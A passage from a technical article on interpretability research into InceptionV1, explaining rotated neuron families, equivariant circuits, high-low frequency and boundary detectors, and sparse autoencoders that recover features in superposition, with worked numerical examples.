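- first: 2 × 3 − 1 × 0 = 6
- second: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2
- third: 2 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3
- fourth: 2 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1

Rotating the curve by a quarter turn changes the early outputs to (0, 3, 1, 0). The same arithmetic then gives (−1, 6, 2, −3), which is the previous result shifted by one place. Rotating the curve therefore has the same effect as reordering the units, as the definition requires.

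Each row of the table is the row above it moved one place to the right, so four numbers determine all sixteen weights. If the weights are also symmetric under mirror reflection, the two weights for curves at 90 degrees must be equal, and three numbers are enough. The reduction grows with the size of the family. Two families of ten units connected by 5×5 filters have 2,500 weights, but only 250 would be independent if the rule held exactly.

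A single irregular weight breaks the pattern. If the 2 in the second row were a 1, the rotated curve would produce a 3 where the original produced a 6, and the second detector would respond too weakly to curves at its own angle. Small differences in weights like this one make real families only roughly equivariant.

The same weights also remove the echoes of the early curve detectors. For example, a curve might produce early outputs of (3, 0, 1, 0), where the 1 is the echo. The later pre-activations are then (5, 0, −1, 0), and the ReLU turns the −1 into zero. Because the rows repeat, the weights remove echoes at all four angles.

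Colour is a real example of the same structure. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights between two layers of units that detect one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it. The earlier unit with the same hue excites a unit in the next layer, units with slightly different hues inhibit it, and units with very different hues have weights close to zero. The weight depends on the distance between the two hues on the colour wheel, just as it depends on the difference in angle for curves. The researchers picked these units because their weights are simple. Other colour units respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complicated connections.

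### Creating, passing on and discarding orientation

Only some circuits connect one rotated family to another. Olah and colleagues distinguish three types of circuit by whether their inputs, their outputs, or both change when the image is transformed, and the weight rule takes a different form in each.

In an invariant-to-equivariant circuit, the inputs have no orientation, so $T(a) = a$. The later units all use the same inputs, and only the arrangement of the weights rotates from one unit to the next. High-low frequency detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in one direction, are built this way from units that detect fine or coarse texture.

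Reflection can produce such a circuit too. InceptionV1 has one unit that detects a human on one side of an animal and another that detects the mirror image. Human detectors excite each unit on the side where the human should be, and inhibit it on the other side. Other units, mainly dog detectors, do the reverse. Flipping the weights of one unit from left to right gives roughly the weights of the other.

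An equivariant-to-invariant circuit discards orientation. Here $T(b) = b$, so a single later unit must have a matching weight from every member of the earlier family, turned to fit that member's angle. The simplest examples combine edge units into a detector of small circles or a detector of diverging lines. In the following sketch, each mark shows the angle of edge that excites the unit at that position:

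```
 small circle      diverging lines

  /   —   \           \   |   /
  |   .   |           —   .   —
  \   —   /           /   |   \
```

Both units use the same edge detectors. The circle unit has positive weights from edges at right angles to a line from the centre, and the unit for diverging lines has positive weights from edges that run along that line. Turning either pattern of weights by 90 degrees leaves it unchanged, so the unit responds equally when its preferred shape is turned by 90 degrees.

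Curve detectors can be combined in the same two ways. They form a circle if they bend around the centre, and a shape that researchers call an evolute if each one bends away from it. The term comes from geometry, where the evolute of an ellipse is a four-pointed star with inward-curving sides.

```
  circle        evolute

    ∩              ∪
  (   )          )   (
    ∪              ∩
```

Suppose a circle unit has, at each of the four positions, a weight of 1 from the matching curve and −1 from the opposite curve. A circle gives a total of 4, and an evolute gives −4. A single arch above the centre gives 1. Rotating the image 90 degrees clockwise turns the arch into a right-bulging curve to the right of the centre, which also gives 1.

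InceptionV1 repeats these circuits at increasing sizes. Curves in conv2d2 form small circles in mixed3a, the curves of mixed3a form medium-sized evolutes in mixed3b, and the curve detectors of mixed3b form large circles and evolutes in mixed4a. Each step uses roughly the same arrangement of weights as the one before, but its parts are larger. Because these weights belong to different layers, making every layer equivariant to rotation would not impose this resemblance.

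Sometimes the network creates an orientation and soon removes it. Units for black and white and units for colour, both mostly without orientation, first combine into a family that detects black and white on one side and colour on the other. These units then combine into units that detect black and white surrounded by colour, or the reverse. The intermediate units distinguish the two sides, so the next layer can detect whether the colour lies on the outside all the way round.

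The connections from early curves to later curves are an equivariant-to-equivariant circuit. Both families contain rotated versions of the same feature, so the weight between two units depends on their relative orientation, as in the four-curve example. A circuit's type can also depend on which transformation is considered. For example, the connections from colour contrasts to line detectors preserve orientation but discard hue.

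### Networks with the copies built in

A network's designer can build in the weight rule instead of relying on training to approximate it. Convolution, the most familiar example, lets a network learn a Gabor filter once and apply it at every position in the image, rather than learn a separate filter for each position. In 2011 Bergstra, Courville and Bengio extended the idea with a model that derived all its filters from a single Gabor filter by shifting, rotating and scaling it. Later designs build rotation into the deeper layers as well.

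*Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) describes a layer that closely resembles the four-curve example. The layer stores one filter and applies four copies of it, each a quarter turn from the last. Rotating the input reorders the four output channels and rotates each one. Theodosis and Ba (2022), in *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure*, compared such a network with an ordinary one trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had learned some filters that looked like rotated versions of each other, while the equivariant network had these copies from the start. *Learning Steerable Filters for Rotation Equivariant CNNs* (2017) found that performance improved with the number of filter orientations until it levelled off.

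Olah and colleagues tested their account of InceptionV1 by training a network of this kind, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They required half of its units to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation, but did not specify which patterns the units should detect. In the layer that corresponds to mixed3b, the network learned sets of units for curves, boundaries between objects, fur that parts in a particular direction, and divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. All of these have counterparts among the large rotated families of InceptionV1.

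The design imposed the copies, so only the patterns that were copied count as evidence. Training filled the sets with curves, fur and boundaries, although other patterns were possible. This suggests that the families in InceptionV1 are useful for recognising photographs, and that the researchers were not merely grouping units that happened to look alike. Olah and colleagues call it a successful prediction. It would be more convincing if someone who did not know the original families had sorted the new units, because resemblance between units is partly a matter of judgement.

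Olah and colleagues call the network's test accuracy at naming objects "abysmal" and say they made no effort to tune the network. More recent results make it unlikely that built-in rotation was the problem. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares an ordinary ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with an equivariant version that has quarter turns built in. When trained from scratch on nine image collections, the equivariant version was more accurate in all 27 paired comparisons, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. Training the ordinary version on rotated copies of the images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points. The comparison with the 2020 network is indirect because the equivariant ConvNeXt differs from it in much more than tuning, including the number of angles.

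Exact symmetry may still be too strict for photographs, in which up and down differ. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (Rahman, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of trained networks so that the networks follow a symmetry to a chosen degree. On ImageNet, this improved performance and made the networks more equivariant. The approximate symmetry of InceptionV1's families may likewise be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has shown that the irregularities help the network.

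### How much equivariance ordinary networks learn

Finding families by eye takes a lot of work, and people may notice the neat cases first, so automatic measurements are a useful check. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) presents an early method, which learns from examples how a layer's outputs change when the image is transformed.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked for rotated copies among single units, and cite the work of Olah and colleagues as their inspiration. They recorded a unit's channel for a rotated image, then searched the layer for the unit whose channel for the original image, once rotated, matched it best. If $S$ is the correlation between two channels, the score of unit $c$ is

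$$\max_{c'}\; S\big(f_c(g\cdot x),\; g\cdot f_{c'}(x)\big).$$

A unit with a perfect rotated partner scores 1. For invariance, they compared the unit only with itself.

In one experiment, researchers trained three versions of a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. The first was trained to classify upright digits, the second to classify digits rotated by random multiples of 90 degrees, and the third to classify both the rotated digits and their rotation. Up to the late layers, rotation equivariance was about the same in all three. It was also much higher than invariance in the early and middle layers, so the networks had learned rotated copies of features in separate channels. A network can therefore form rotated families even if its task doesn't require recognising rotated objects, because upright digits already contain strokes at many angles, just as upright photographs contain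 curves in every orientation.

Bruintjes and colleagues also measured networks trained on ImageNet, including Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1. The early parts of all the networks had more equivariance than invariance. The convolutional networks had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than the other two networks, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. This agrees with what researchers saw in InceptionV1. But each score is the best match among all the units of a layer, so a layer with many units can score higher by chance.

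The search for rotated partners misses other forms of equivariance. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) gives the example of a filter much like the three-by-three edge filter in the first section. Rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the bright and dark sides of an edge, so the filter's outputs change sign as well as position. They change in a perfectly regular way, but a test that accounts only for the change in position gives a large error.

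The researchers' alternative measure tests whether the outputs for the original and rotated images determine each other, without assuming how they are related. They could calculate this exactly for tiny black-and-white images, where the edge filter scored the maximum of 1 for a half turn and 0.195 for a quarter turn. Real layers have too many possible outputs for that calculation, so the researchers compared which images a layer represents as similar before and after rotation. On networks that process sets of points, the mismatch was 0.46 before training, 0.042 after ordinary training and 0.009 after training on rotated examples. Training on rotated examples also made most networks more consistent in image tasks, except when the task was to add colour to images.

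Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a layer to be equivariant. The test also doesn't show whether individual units are copies of one another, because a regular relation between whole layers can exist without such copies. It therefore measures something broader than neuron families.

Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, examined a trained network's weights directly. They flipped all the filters left to right and reordered the units so that each flipped filter lined up with the most similar original, then averaged the weights of the two versions. Averaging changes nothing if every filter is symmetrical or has a mirror image in the network, because the two versions are then the same. Otherwise, averaging blurs the filters and accuracy drops.

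Averaging an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with its mirror image reduced accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. Averaging two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 reduces accuracy by about 20 points, even after reordering. So the network is much more similar to its own mirror image than to another network trained for the same task. When Bökman and Kahl also trained the network to give the same answer for an image and its reflection, the drop in accuracy almost vanished. Accuracy fell further for networks trained without labels, by about 6 to 12 points, although their training also included flipped images.

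Bökman and Kahl offer an explanation for why training produces mirrored pairs of filters. Suppose a network is trained on photographs that are as likely to appear flipped as not. A second network starts with flipped copies of the first one's random filters and trains on flipped versions of the same photographs in the same order. It remains the first network's mirror image at every step, and it is an equally likely result of training. Entezari and colleagues conjecture that two networks trained on the same data usually become nearly the same once their units are reordered. If so, the network must be close to its own mirror image, and its filters must come in mirrored pairs or be symmetrical. This argument does not explain the rotated families of InceptionV1, because photographs are not equally common at every angle.

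Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove a related result without relying on that conjecture. Suppose a network gives exactly the same answer for an image and its reflection. Flipping all its first-layer filters then leaves its answers unchanged. Suppose the network is also identifiable, which in the simplest case means that two sets of weights compute the same function only if one is a reordering of the other. Then the flipped filters must be the original filters in a different order. The full theorem extends this to every layer and to other transformations.

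The argument depends on whether real networks are identifiable. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some activation functions but have only partial results for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(r) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-r) = r$, which also explained the opposite pairs of Gabor filters. A network can use a pair of opposite neurons to pass a signal through a layer unchanged, so it can respect a symmetry overall without having mirrored twins in that layer.

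Shahverdi and colleagues saw this in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With tanh, a smooth activation function for which the theorem holds, almost every first-layer filter was symmetrical or had a mirrored twin, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, which satisfies the same identity as ReLU, many filters had an opposite copy instead. In a GELU network trained to reproduce its input, the first layer's equivariance error for reflection was 0.40, compared with 0.029 for tanh. The error was only 0.11 in the next layer, because the second set of weights can subtract one member of each opposite pair from the other and recover the original signal.

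## Detectors of texture change and of object boundaries

Fifteen units in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other side contains coarse or smooth texture. "Frequency" here means spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern alternates between light and dark over a given distance. A sharp photograph of grass has a high spatial frequency, and blurring the photograph lowers it.

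Curve detectors were easy to predict, because neuroscientists had already found them in animals and edges are their obvious components. Nobody in the Circuits group had predicted high-low frequency detectors, which at first confused Olah and colleagues. They later suggested that the detectors might be a small example of people learning about a useful visual feature from a network. This family is a good test of the methods that worked on curves, because researchers are less likely to read a feature into ambiguous evidence when they don't expect to find it.

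### Pictures, photographs and drawn textures

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) began with feature visualizations. Each image had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, and the direction of the change differed between units. For unit 136, this contrast remained even when they also optimized the images for variety, which suggests that the unit has no second preference of similar strength.

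A change of texture is enough to excite unit 136. Many of the photographs that excite it most show a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. A detector of foreground objects could respond to these photographs too, but unit 136 also responds to an MP3 player where its brushed metal meets the shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, which is not the boundary of any object.

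For a more controlled test, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images in steps and varied the ratio between the two frequencies to check that the results did not depend on one pair of patterns. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full 360 degrees. Line detectors do not have to cover the full circle, but these units do, because rotating the image by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides and produces a different stimulus.

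The drawings contain no objects, so they show texture apart from the objects that usually have it. There is less evidence about these units' weak responses than about those of curve detectors. Cammarata labeled photographs across the whole range of unit 379's responses, but Schubert and colleagues did not do the same for these units, so it is less clear how much of their ordinary activity comes from changes in texture.

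### Where the direction comes from

A high-low frequency detector could get its direction in two ways. Conv2d2 might already contain directional detectors of texture change, which mixed3a copies or refines, much as the curve detectors of mixed3b refine earlier curves. Or conv2d2 might detect only fine and coarse texture, without direction, and the arrangement of the weights between conv2d2 and mixed3a would supply the direction.

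The weights support the second explanation. Most conv2d2 units with strong weights to unit 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The inputs to the other detectors are divided in the same way, at other angles. More surprisingly, the conv2d2 units fall into the same two clusters for every detector in the family. One cluster responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones. In Olah and colleagues' terms, this is an invariant-to-equivariant circuit.

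Schubert and colleagues noticed that the strengths of the weights along each column follow the ratio 1, 2, 1. The following weights, simplified for illustration, connect the fine-texture cluster to two detectors:

```
 fine on the left      fine on top

  1    0   −1           1    2    1
  2    0   −2           0    0    0
  1    0   −1          −1   −2   −1
```

The weights from the coarse-texture cluster have the same sizes and the opposite signs. Suppose that the fine cluster outputs 1 wherever the texture is fine, the coarse cluster outputs 1 wherever it is coarse, and both output 0.5 at a position that straddles the border. With a bias of −3, the detector on the left gives these results:

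| Texture | From the fine cluster | From the coarse cluster | Bias | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the left, coarse on the right | 4 | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Turned by 90 degrees | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Turned by 180 degrees | −4 | −4 | −3 | −11 |
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The toy detector responds over a limited range of angles, although neither cluster is selective for angle. It does not respond to uniform texture, just as an edge filter does not respond to an evenly white patch.

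These numbers form a Sobel filter, a classic tool for finding edges in brightness, but here it runs over a map of texture. The units surprised the people who found them, but vision scientists already had a similar account of how people see texture, the filter-rectify-filter model. As *Task-dependent contribution to edge-based versus region-based texture perception* describes it, small filters detect the elements of a texture, a further step makes all their outputs positive, and larger filters detect how those outputs vary across the image. InceptionV1 does roughly the same with Gabor filters, ReLUs and the 3×3 filters of mixed3a.

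### Splitting the weights into two factors

People who sort weights by eye may see two clusters because they find two clusters easy to understand. As a check, Schubert and colleagues used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few groups of units and a spatial pattern for each group:

$$W_{o,i}(d) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} S_{o,k}(d)\, C_{k,i}, \qquad C_{k,i} \geq 0.$$

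Here $W_{o,i}(d)$ is the expanded weight from conv2d2 unit $i$ to detector $o$ at position $d$. The channel factor $C_{k,i}$ is how strongly unit $i$ belongs to group $k$. The spatial factor $S_{o,k}(d)$ is how strongly group $k$ excites or inhibits detector $o$ at position $d$. If a unit has a channel factor of 2 for the fine-texture group, and that group's spatial factor is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, the formula predicts weights of 2 on the left and −2 on the right.

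Six detectors have 6 × 9 × 192 = 10,368 expanded weights from conv2d2. Describing them with two groups takes 384 numbers for membership and 108 for the spatial patterns, or 492 in all. Because all the detectors share the same groups, their differences in angle must come from the spatial patterns.

Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, define the aim as minimizing the total squared error of the approximation. A common procedure alternates between the two factors. It solves for the best spatial patterns with the memberships fixed, then improves the memberships with the patterns fixed, without letting any membership fall below zero. Gillis and Kumar prove that finding the best solution is NP-hard even for a single group, so no known method does it efficiently for every table. In practice the procedure finds a good solution, which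 can depend on where it starts.

At least one factor has to allow negative numbers, because the weights have both signs. The spatial factor is a sensible choice, since a group can excite a detector at one position and inhibit it at another. Negative membership in a group would be harder to interpret. *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) uses clustering to explain why memberships are kept non-negative. Ordinary clustering puts each item in exactly one group, so every membership is 1 or 0, and the paper's method allows any number from zero upwards. In a small example with two groups, this constraint increased the approximation error only from 0.27940 to 0.27944.

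If units could have negative membership in a group, the toy detectors would need only one group. Fine-texture units would belong to it positively and coarse-texture units negatively, and a single spatial pattern would produce all the weights. The constraint against negative membership splits this group into two, with opposite spatial patterns. Gillis and Kumar prove that, in general, the constraint never requires more than one additional group for an exact match.

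Schubert and colleagues found that the spatial patterns of the two groups are very nearly opposite. That would happen in any table of weights with one dominant pattern of mixed signs, whatever the units responded to, so it is weaker evidence for the account than what the units on each list detect.

Feature visualizations of the two groups show a generic fine pattern and a generic coarse one. Several conv2d2 units contribute to each group. In the fine group, the five highest memberships range from 0.55 to 0.93, so no single conv2d2 unit is the network's detector of fine texture. Tracing the weights back one more layer, to conv2d1, produces a similar pair of groups.

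The pictures might still show particular textures that happen to be fine or coarse. To rule this out, the researchers drew images that each contained a texture of one frequency, varied the frequency and angle, and calculated each group's response. The fine group responded to high frequencies and the coarse group to low ones, mostly regardless of angle. Some dependence on angle was unavoidable because the researchers made the textures from two sets of waves at right angles, which look different after some rotations.

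The fine group responds mainly to high-frequency texture, but bright greens and magentas also excite it slightly. This may be why the detectors' feature visualizations contain those colours only on the fine side.

Unit 181 of conv2d2 appears to be an exception to the circuit, because it already responds to a contrast between textures. If mixed3a passed this signal on, the weights from unit 181 to a high-low frequency detector should form a positive stripe down the middle of the filter, where the texture changes. Its weights to unit 70, one such detector, instead resemble those of the fine-texture group, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall, so unit 70 seems to make little use of unit 181's spatial structure. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unit 181 may simply respond more strongly to fine texture.

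The network's design may also make the two groups look cleaner. The connections from conv2d2 to these detectors pass through a bottleneck, so their weights are the product of 1×1 and 3×3 filters, which is already a kind of factorization. Each bottleneck channel mixes some conv2d2 units, and the 3×3 filters then give that mixture a spatial pattern. But the bottleneck has 96 channels, so it can't by itself reduce the weights to two groups. Schubert and colleagues also found similar groups in other networks without the bottleneck.

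### Boundary units in mixed3b

Gradient descent tends to develop a feature only if later layers can use it. To find out what the network uses texture changes for, Schubert and colleagues ranked the units of mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from the whole family. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries, mostly between objects. The other twelve are more varied. The family also contributes to detectors of bumps, lines, curves and textures, and to unit 365, which responds to an hourglass shape.

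An object boundary unit responds where one object meets another or meets the background. Some of its strongest weights come from edge detectors, but shadows and printed stripes also have brightness edges. Because an edge alone is poor evidence of a boundary, the unit combines several cues.

Unit 345 responds to vertical boundaries. Its inputs include high-low frequency detectors, edges, colour contrasts and detectors of the ends of lines. Line ends are useful because a line on a distant surface often stops where a nearer object covers it. Suppose each cue adds 1 and the bias is −1.5. The edge of a shadow changes only the brightness, so the pre-activation is −0.5. A sharply focused cup in front of a blurred wall may differ from the wall in brightness, colour and texture, which gives 1.5. If the cup and the wall have the same colour, the remaining two cues still give 0.5.

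*Modeling second-order boundary perception* notes that the two sides of a natural boundary differ in several cues, and that people can combine differences in brightness with differences in texture. Some boundary-finding programs also combined brightness, colour and texture before deep learning became common. InceptionV1 learned a similar combination while being trained to classify objects.

The positive weights from high-low frequency detectors to unit 345 lie along a vertical line. They come from detectors for both directions of texture change, so it doesn't matter which side is textured. With the toy detector, when fine texture lies on the left, the detector for that direction outputs 5, while its opposite has a pre-activation of −11 and outputs 0. A later unit with a weight of 1 from each receives 5 + 0 = 5. Swapping the textures gives 0 + 5 = 5. Complex Gabor units use the same method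 to respond regardless of which side of an edge is dark.

Without the ReLU, the later unit would receive 5 − 11 = −6 from either boundary and −3 − 3 = −6 from a uniform texture, so it could not detect a boundary. This is why the expanded weights between unit 345 and the fine-texture units of conv2d2 wrongly make them appear unconnected.

Factorization also works less well on unit 345 than on the detectors that feed it. Detectors for opposite directions have very similar weights to unit 345, so the basic method puts them in one group. *Visualizing Weights* notes that such a group is hard to analyse because it mixes fine-to-coarse changes with coarse-to-fine ones. Giving every unit its own groups also makes it harder to see how the units fit together across the network.

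Boundary units 151, 368 and 376 also respond similarly to opposite directions of texture change. The two detectors in each opposite pair have very similar weights to a given boundary unit. The next section describes a boundary unit that has more than one function and splits into two features.

### How inhibition signals a continuous surface

High-low frequency detectors inhibit some mixed3b units at particular positions and angles. A strong negative weight means that a change of texture at that position is evidence against the later unit's preferred shape, in which the surface should continue there without a boundary.

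Suppose a unit detects upright strips such as fence posts. It has a weight of 1 from each detector of vertical boundaries on its left and right, a weight of −1 from detectors of horizontal boundaries in the middle, and a bias of −1. A post has a boundary on each side but none across the middle, because it is the same wood all the way up, so the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the unit responds. Two boxes of different materials, stacked to the same outline, also have a boundary across the middle, so the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and the unit doesn't respond.

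A detector that detects no texture change outputs 0, so a continuous surface adds nothing to the unit's total, while a break inhibits the unit. The evidence for the strip therefore has to come from its two sides. A blank patch is also continuous but has no sides to detect, so the unit stays at −1.

Schubert and colleagues describe real weights of this kind for unit 314, which detects double boundaries. Its strong positive weights match places where the preferred shape has a boundary at a certain angle, while the strong negative ones match places where a boundary could have been but the object continues. Like unit 345, it responds to the angle of the texture change, regardless of which side is finer. In mixed4a and later layers, the same boundary and continuity signals help detect more complex object shapes.

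## Missing family members and units with several roles

The ten curve detectors leave gaps at some angles. The same branch of mixed3b also contains double-curve units, such as unit 359, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Superposition, in which one feature is spread over several units, could explain both the gaps and the double-curve units. A missing detector may exist as a combination of units, and a double-curve unit may belong to several such combinations.

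### How four units can represent six curves

The simplest way for a layer to represent features is to give each one its own unit, so that four units represent four features. The same four units can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair:

```
           unit 1   unit 2   unit 3   unit 4
curve A      1        1        0        0
curve B      1        0        1        0
curve C      1        0        0        1
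curve D      0        1        1        0
curve E      0        1        0        1
curve F      0        0        1        1
```

A later unit can still detect curve A if it has a weight of 1 from each of units 1 and 2 and a bias of −1. Curve A activates both units, so the later unit outputs 2 − 1 = 1. Curves B, C, D and E each activate only one of the two, so the output is 0. Curve F activates neither, which gives −1, and the ReLU turns this into 0. The same arrangement works for each of the other five curves.

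Testing the units one at a time would be misleading. Unit 1 responds to curves A, B and C, so it seems to have three roles. No unit responds to curve A alone, so the detector for curve A's angle seems to be missing.

The scheme fails when certain curves appear together. Curves A and F together activate all four units, as do curves B and E, so a later unit can't distinguish the two pairs. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur at the same place. Curves are good candidates because a curve detector stays at zero on most image crops.

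Each row of the table is a direction in a space with one dimension per unit. A four-dimensional space can hold only four directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold more if some overlap a little. To find features in superposition, a researcher has to recover these directions from the activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder recovers the directions

A sparse autoencoder approximates $x$, the list of a layer's outputs at one position in an image, as

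$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, which is never negative. The autoencoder calculates each strength from $x$ with a weighted sum, a bias and a ReLU, just as a unit in the network does with its own inputs. In the example above, curve A has the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) and a strength of 1.

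There are usually several times as many features as units. Without further constraints, the autoencoder could reproduce $x$ perfectly by giving each unit its own feature, which would reveal nothing new. Training therefore minimises a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, scaled by the sparsity weight $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

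The penalty is lower when a single feature's direction matches a whole recurring pattern. If the autoencoder reconstructs (1, 1, 0, 0) from separate features for units 1 and 2, each has a strength of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature along the diagonal reconstructs the same pattern with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$.

Raising $\lambda$ also removes weak features. Suppose the data contain one feature with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of $a$. If the estimated strength is $f$, the loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Lowering $\lambda$ therefore improves the reconstruction but uses more features, some of which may mean little on their own.

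### New curve features and split units

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on all five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as units. In mixed3a the autoencoders covered only the 3×3 branch, and in mixed3b only the 5×5 branch, where 96 units expanded eightfold to 768 features. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, in proportion to the size of their activations, because most positions, such as those in the background, produce small activations. Training ran for five billion samples, about 500 passes through the data.

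Gorton interpreted each feature using feature visualization and photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's strongest response. For curves, Gorton also repeated the tests with drawn stimuli from *Curve Detectors*. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in several of the gaps, at angles where no unit's response peaked.

This shows that the layer carries usable information about the missing angles, but not that it contains hidden detectors for them. Suppose two ordinary detectors are 50 degrees apart, and each outputs 1 at its own angle, 0.7 at 25 degrees away and 0.2 at 50 degrees away. Their outputs add up to 1.4 halfway between them and 1.2 at either detector's own angle, so a feature that adds the two outputs with a bias of −1.2 responds most strongly in the middle of the gap. Two broad, overlapping tuning curves are enough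 to produce this response without superposition.

Gorton found that the double-curve unit, unit 359, contributes mainly to three features. One responds to a left curve, one to a right curve and one to both. The third could have been a failure of the autoencoder, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity weights. As the weight increased, the double-curve feature's strongest response fell, while the left and right features' strongest responses rose.

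This result is informative because of the sparsity penalty in the loss. If the left curve has its own direction, describing it as partly "left curve" and partly "double curve" incurs a larger total penalty than using the left-curve feature alone. A higher sparsity weight increases that difference, so the autoencoder should rely less on the double-curve feature. The general shrinkage caused by a higher weight can't explain the result, because it would have weakened all three features.

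The experiment is good evidence that the layer distinguishes the left curve from the right one, although unit 359 responds to both. It doesn't show whether later layers use the distinction. Some later units might use unit 359 as a union over cases, where either curve will do. The weights from mixed3b to mixed4a could help settle this.

Gorton gives two further examples of units that split into several features:

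- Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to object boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder separates it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both at the same angle.
- Unit 44 of conv2d1, which the hand sorting could not place, splits into features of several kinds. It is the most important unit for feature 196, which appears to detect brightness gradients and little else.

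Splitting unit 376 matters for sorting features into families because the unit's preference for fur had obscured a more general boundary feature. Such a feature can be a regular member of the boundary family even if no unit represents it cleanly.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents these cases as examples, not a systematic survey. Gorton believes they reflect a general trend but doesn't try to prove it, so the paper doesn't establish what share of the features are interpretable or how many families have missing members.

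The restriction to single branches also mattered more than Gorton expected. When Gorton later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight there, and many features seemed to be spread over several branches. The features concentrated in the 5×5 branch were disproportionately curve detectors, which supports the earlier finding that the branch specialises in curves. The original curve features remain valid, but the family may have more members spread over several branches.

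### Finding a family by rotating the photograph

An ordinary sparse autoencoder returns a list of features without identifying which are rotated copies of each other. Comparing the features' directions doesn't solve this, because a curve and its rotated copy, such as an arch and a bowl, may activate entirely different units. To address this, Gorton developed the group crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns how each feature changes when the image is transformed.

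Gorton rotated each photograph to 16 angles, mirrored each rotation, and recorded the activations of mixed3b at the corresponding position in all 32 versions. The crosscoder receives only the activations for the original photograph but has to reconstruct all 32 sets. Each feature therefore has one strength and 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version.

With only four quarter turns, the blocks of three features might look like this, where each symbol stands for the activations that the shape produces:

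```
rotation         0°    90°   180°   270°
arch             ∩     )     ∪      (
right curve      )     ∪     (      ∩
level line       —     |     —      |
```

Moving the second row one place to the right, with the last block going to the front, gives the first row. Gorton's measure of similarity tries every such rearrangement $g$ and keeps the best match:

$$S_{ij} = \max_g\, \cos(d_i,\; g\cdot d_j).$$

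The cosine of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction, so the arch and the right curve score 1 and count as copies of one feature. Comparing the blocks within a row also shows the feature's own symmetry. Gorton found that the blocks of curve features match again only after a full turn, while those of a line feature match after half a turn.

The crosscoder's families formed more distinct clusters than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on a map that places similar features close together. Some clusters had an internal order, such as one that ran from rounded to angular shapes, including divots and corners. Neighbouring features may therefore differ gradually even when the angle is ignored.

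The method is better at finding families than at counting their members, because the researcher chooses the 16 rotation angles and the method deliberately treats a feature and its rotated copies as the same. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds in a similar assumption. It keeps feature strengths the same when the input is transformed, and uses a separate learned linear map to represent how the activations change.

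### Ten detectors or one continuous curve

The example with six curves and four units treated the curves as unrelated features, but real curves are ordered by angle. A small rotation should change the activations only slightly, so neighbouring angles should have similar directions. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that superposition alone does not account for this order. If the list of features captured everything important, a map of their directions should look random, but such maps contain a lot of structure.

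An alternative is to treat the whole family as one feature with an adjustable angle. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, its direction $d(\theta)$ traces a closed loop (a one-dimensional manifold) in the space of activations. A curve of strength $f$ contributes $f\,d(\theta)$, so the strength determines the distance from zero and the angle determines the position on the loop.

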